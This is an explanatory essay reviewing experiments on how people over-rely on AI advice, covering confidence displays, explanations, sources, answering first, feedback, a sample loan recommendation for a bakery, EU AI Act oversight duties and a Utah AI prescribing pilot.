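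*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could convey their confidence to people, measuring that confidence by the probability a model assigned to its answer. For a randomly picked pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model assigned a higher probability to the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only about 59 to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance.

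The researchers then had models write explanations that included the words "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". When the wording matched the model's confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers did not improve. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much unless you know a better one or can look it up.

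Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 participants eight difficult medical questions and gave them answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could also open links or search the web. The display showed uncertainty for the whole answer, for each step of the argument, for each word, or not at all.

| Uncertainty shown for | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
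|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Showing uncertainty for each word made people agree with the AI more often overall, whereas Bo and colleagues found the opposite with highlighted words. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the tasks were different and Bo's participants had already committed to an answer. The step-by-step display led people to open links less often, on 32% of questions compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

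The displays could only be as good as the model's estimates of its uncertainty. The researchers chose not to adjust those estimates because current methods often produce overconfident ones.

People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked. In the paper's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had only small effects on how people perceived an answer, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct.

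### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Explanations often make an answer more convincing without helping people spot mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with a right or wrong answer from an AI, and the researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

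| What came with the AI's answer | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the most useful comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. Adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers by 6 points without reducing agreement with right ones.

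Showing only the sources, without the explanation, would protect people better from wrong answers but help them less when the AI is right. By a rough calculation from these results, the explanation is worth keeping if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

All the sources in the experiment were real and most were accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who open sources may be more careful in general. Links can also mislead, as when dermatologists gave up correct answers because they thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer.

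Three of the AI's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the contradictory explanations and 83% of the other wrong ones. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so the questions may account for some of the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. They could not test whether highlighting them would make people reject right answers, because none of the right answers contained a contradiction.

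Another approach is to give people arguments on both sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. These rates follow from the published figures:

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
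|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Arguments for it | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Arguments for the model's answer mostly made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Adding arguments against it made them more selective, but they also accepted fewer right answers than people who saw only the arguments for it. Overall accuracy rose from 54% to 60%, but each group had just 25 people and, by a rough calculation, chance could explain the increase. People who read the model's full reasoning also reached 60%, mainly by accepting more right answers.

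Even these 2026 experiments used older models. Villavicencio and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and Palod and colleagues used answers from DeepSeek R1. Both teams also made sure half the answers were wrong. Current models are right much more often on questions like these, so making people generally more reluctant to accept advice would now do more harm than it did in the experiments.

### Answering first

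People who record their own answer before seeing an AI's have something to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this before ChatGPT existed. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, because they push people to think before they follow advice. The researchers analysed the three designs together, and found no significant differences between them when they compared them afterwards:

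| Choosing the ingredient to replace | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% |

People rejected many more of the AI's wrong suggestions but did no better overall, so they must have become less accurate when the AI was right. By a rough calculation, their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. On the questions the AI got wrong, people using these designs still did worse than people without AI, who were right 49% of the time.

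All the participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, so it doesn't test whether answering first helps. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis scored about the same as those who saw it first, but GPT-4's analysis was usually good. Answering first is likely to help most when the reviewer knows the subject and the model makes mistakes that the reviewer would not.

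Software can also prompt people to think about the advice after they read it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions about an AI's answer made people better at noticing flawed claims.

### Training, rewards and feedback

Short courses can change how people question a chatbot. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school students who had attended a workshop on AI were less likely than a control group to accept vaguely worded prompts in a science task. They also asked more follow-up questions and were better at judging the answers. Their final scores were only modestly higher, and scores were low in both groups.

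There is less evidence for other kinds of training. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some of the 313 US adults recruited played the part of a language model in training. They then rated their own knowledge of AI higher (55 versus 51 points), but that doesn't show that they would reject bad advice. The trial of doctors trained to use AI in Pakistan had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helps.

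Rewards and feedback have the best results so far. When Shaw and Nave paid people for correct puzzle answers and showed them their mistakes, people adopted far fewer wrong answers from the chatbot and no fewer right ones. The feedback may have mattered more than the money, since most people still accepted wrong answers in the film quiz, where they could lose money but got no feedback.

Feedback is harder to give in many jobs than in a puzzle. A recruiter, for example, rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. An employer could instead mix past cases with known outcomes into reviewers' work, including some with wrong recommendations, and show reviewers how they did. It would have to report both the wrong recommendations they accepted and the correct ones they rejected, because reviewers who hear only about the first kind of error can avoid it by rejecting every recommendation.

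### Rewriting a recommendation

Suppose a bakery asks its bank for £40,000 to buy a second oven, and a language model writes a recommendation for the loan file. The bare version reads "Decline the application." A loan officer who receives this can accept it or start the analysis again. A fuller version, with invented details, might look like this:

| Part | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Do not approve £40,000 yet. |
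| Grounds | The business had £9,000 left after costs in 2025 (page 4). Repayments would be £10,200 a year (page 2), and bank rules require 1.2 times that amount, or £12,240. |
| Missing facts | The 2026 accounts are not in the file. The owner mentions a supermarket contract (page 7), but there is no signed copy. |
| Confidence | High that the 2025 figures are too low. Low that the 2026 figures will be. |
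| Alternatives | Lend £25,000 if the owner can pay the rest. Repayments would be £6,375 a year, which the 2025 figures cover. Or wait for the 2026 accounts. |
| What would change it | Approve if new accounts or a signed contract show at least £12,240 a year left after costs. |

The officer can now check a few numbers and phone the owner about the contract. If the owner has signed it, the officer has a clear reason to reconsider, which the bare version would not have given.

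The evidence is best for including page numbers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources reduced overreliance while explanations alone increased it, so the reasons for a recommendation should cite documents that the officer can open. But the experiment tested trivia questions with web links, and many people ignored the links.

The evidence for stating the model's confidence is weaker. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, it helped people judge answers but did not improve their decisions. The example describes what the model is unsure about instead of giving a single percentage, because people interpret percentages very differently. No experiment described here compared those two formats in a professional's file.

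Listing alternatives resembles giving arguments for and against an answer, which Palod and colleagues tested, but their study was small, and an alternative loan is not quite the same as an argument against refusing one. The closest evidence for listing missing facts comes from Bo and colleagues' disclaimer, which told people that the model might lack information but not which information. None of these experiments tested the effect of stating what would change the recommendation. Including this is sensible because it tells the officer what to find out, but its effect is unknown.

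The fuller version could also do harm. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A wrong recommendation might therefore persuade more officers if it had six parts than if it had three words. The bank could test this on old loans with known outcomes by randomly giving officers one version or the other, and by having some of them record a decision before reading it. If the software's supplier earned more when the bank approved loans, the file should disclose that too, although disclosure did little to protect investors from a biased chatbot.

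### What laws and companies ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on them too much), and override their output. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

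The evidence so far suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard, since people have often behaved the same way even when they were warned or trusted the advice less. Letting reviewers override a recommendation is more useful, but only if they have the time and information to recognise a bad one.

AI companies have also written rules for how their models should give advice. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes human agency one of five values for its models, along with honesty and transparency. OpenAI also tells its models to serve what people value, usually by following their instructions. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make their own decisions, to be open about its uncertainty, and not to encourage reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection. These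 documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and are not evidence that users make better decisions.

Regulators can also reduce human review gradually as a system builds up a record. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can prescribe acne treatments to new patients from a short list of skin products. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews prescriptions after the AI issues them. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

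The early stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they find none in 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. These limits assume the physicians notice every mistake, which automation bias makes less likely. Utah could check this by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's prescription.
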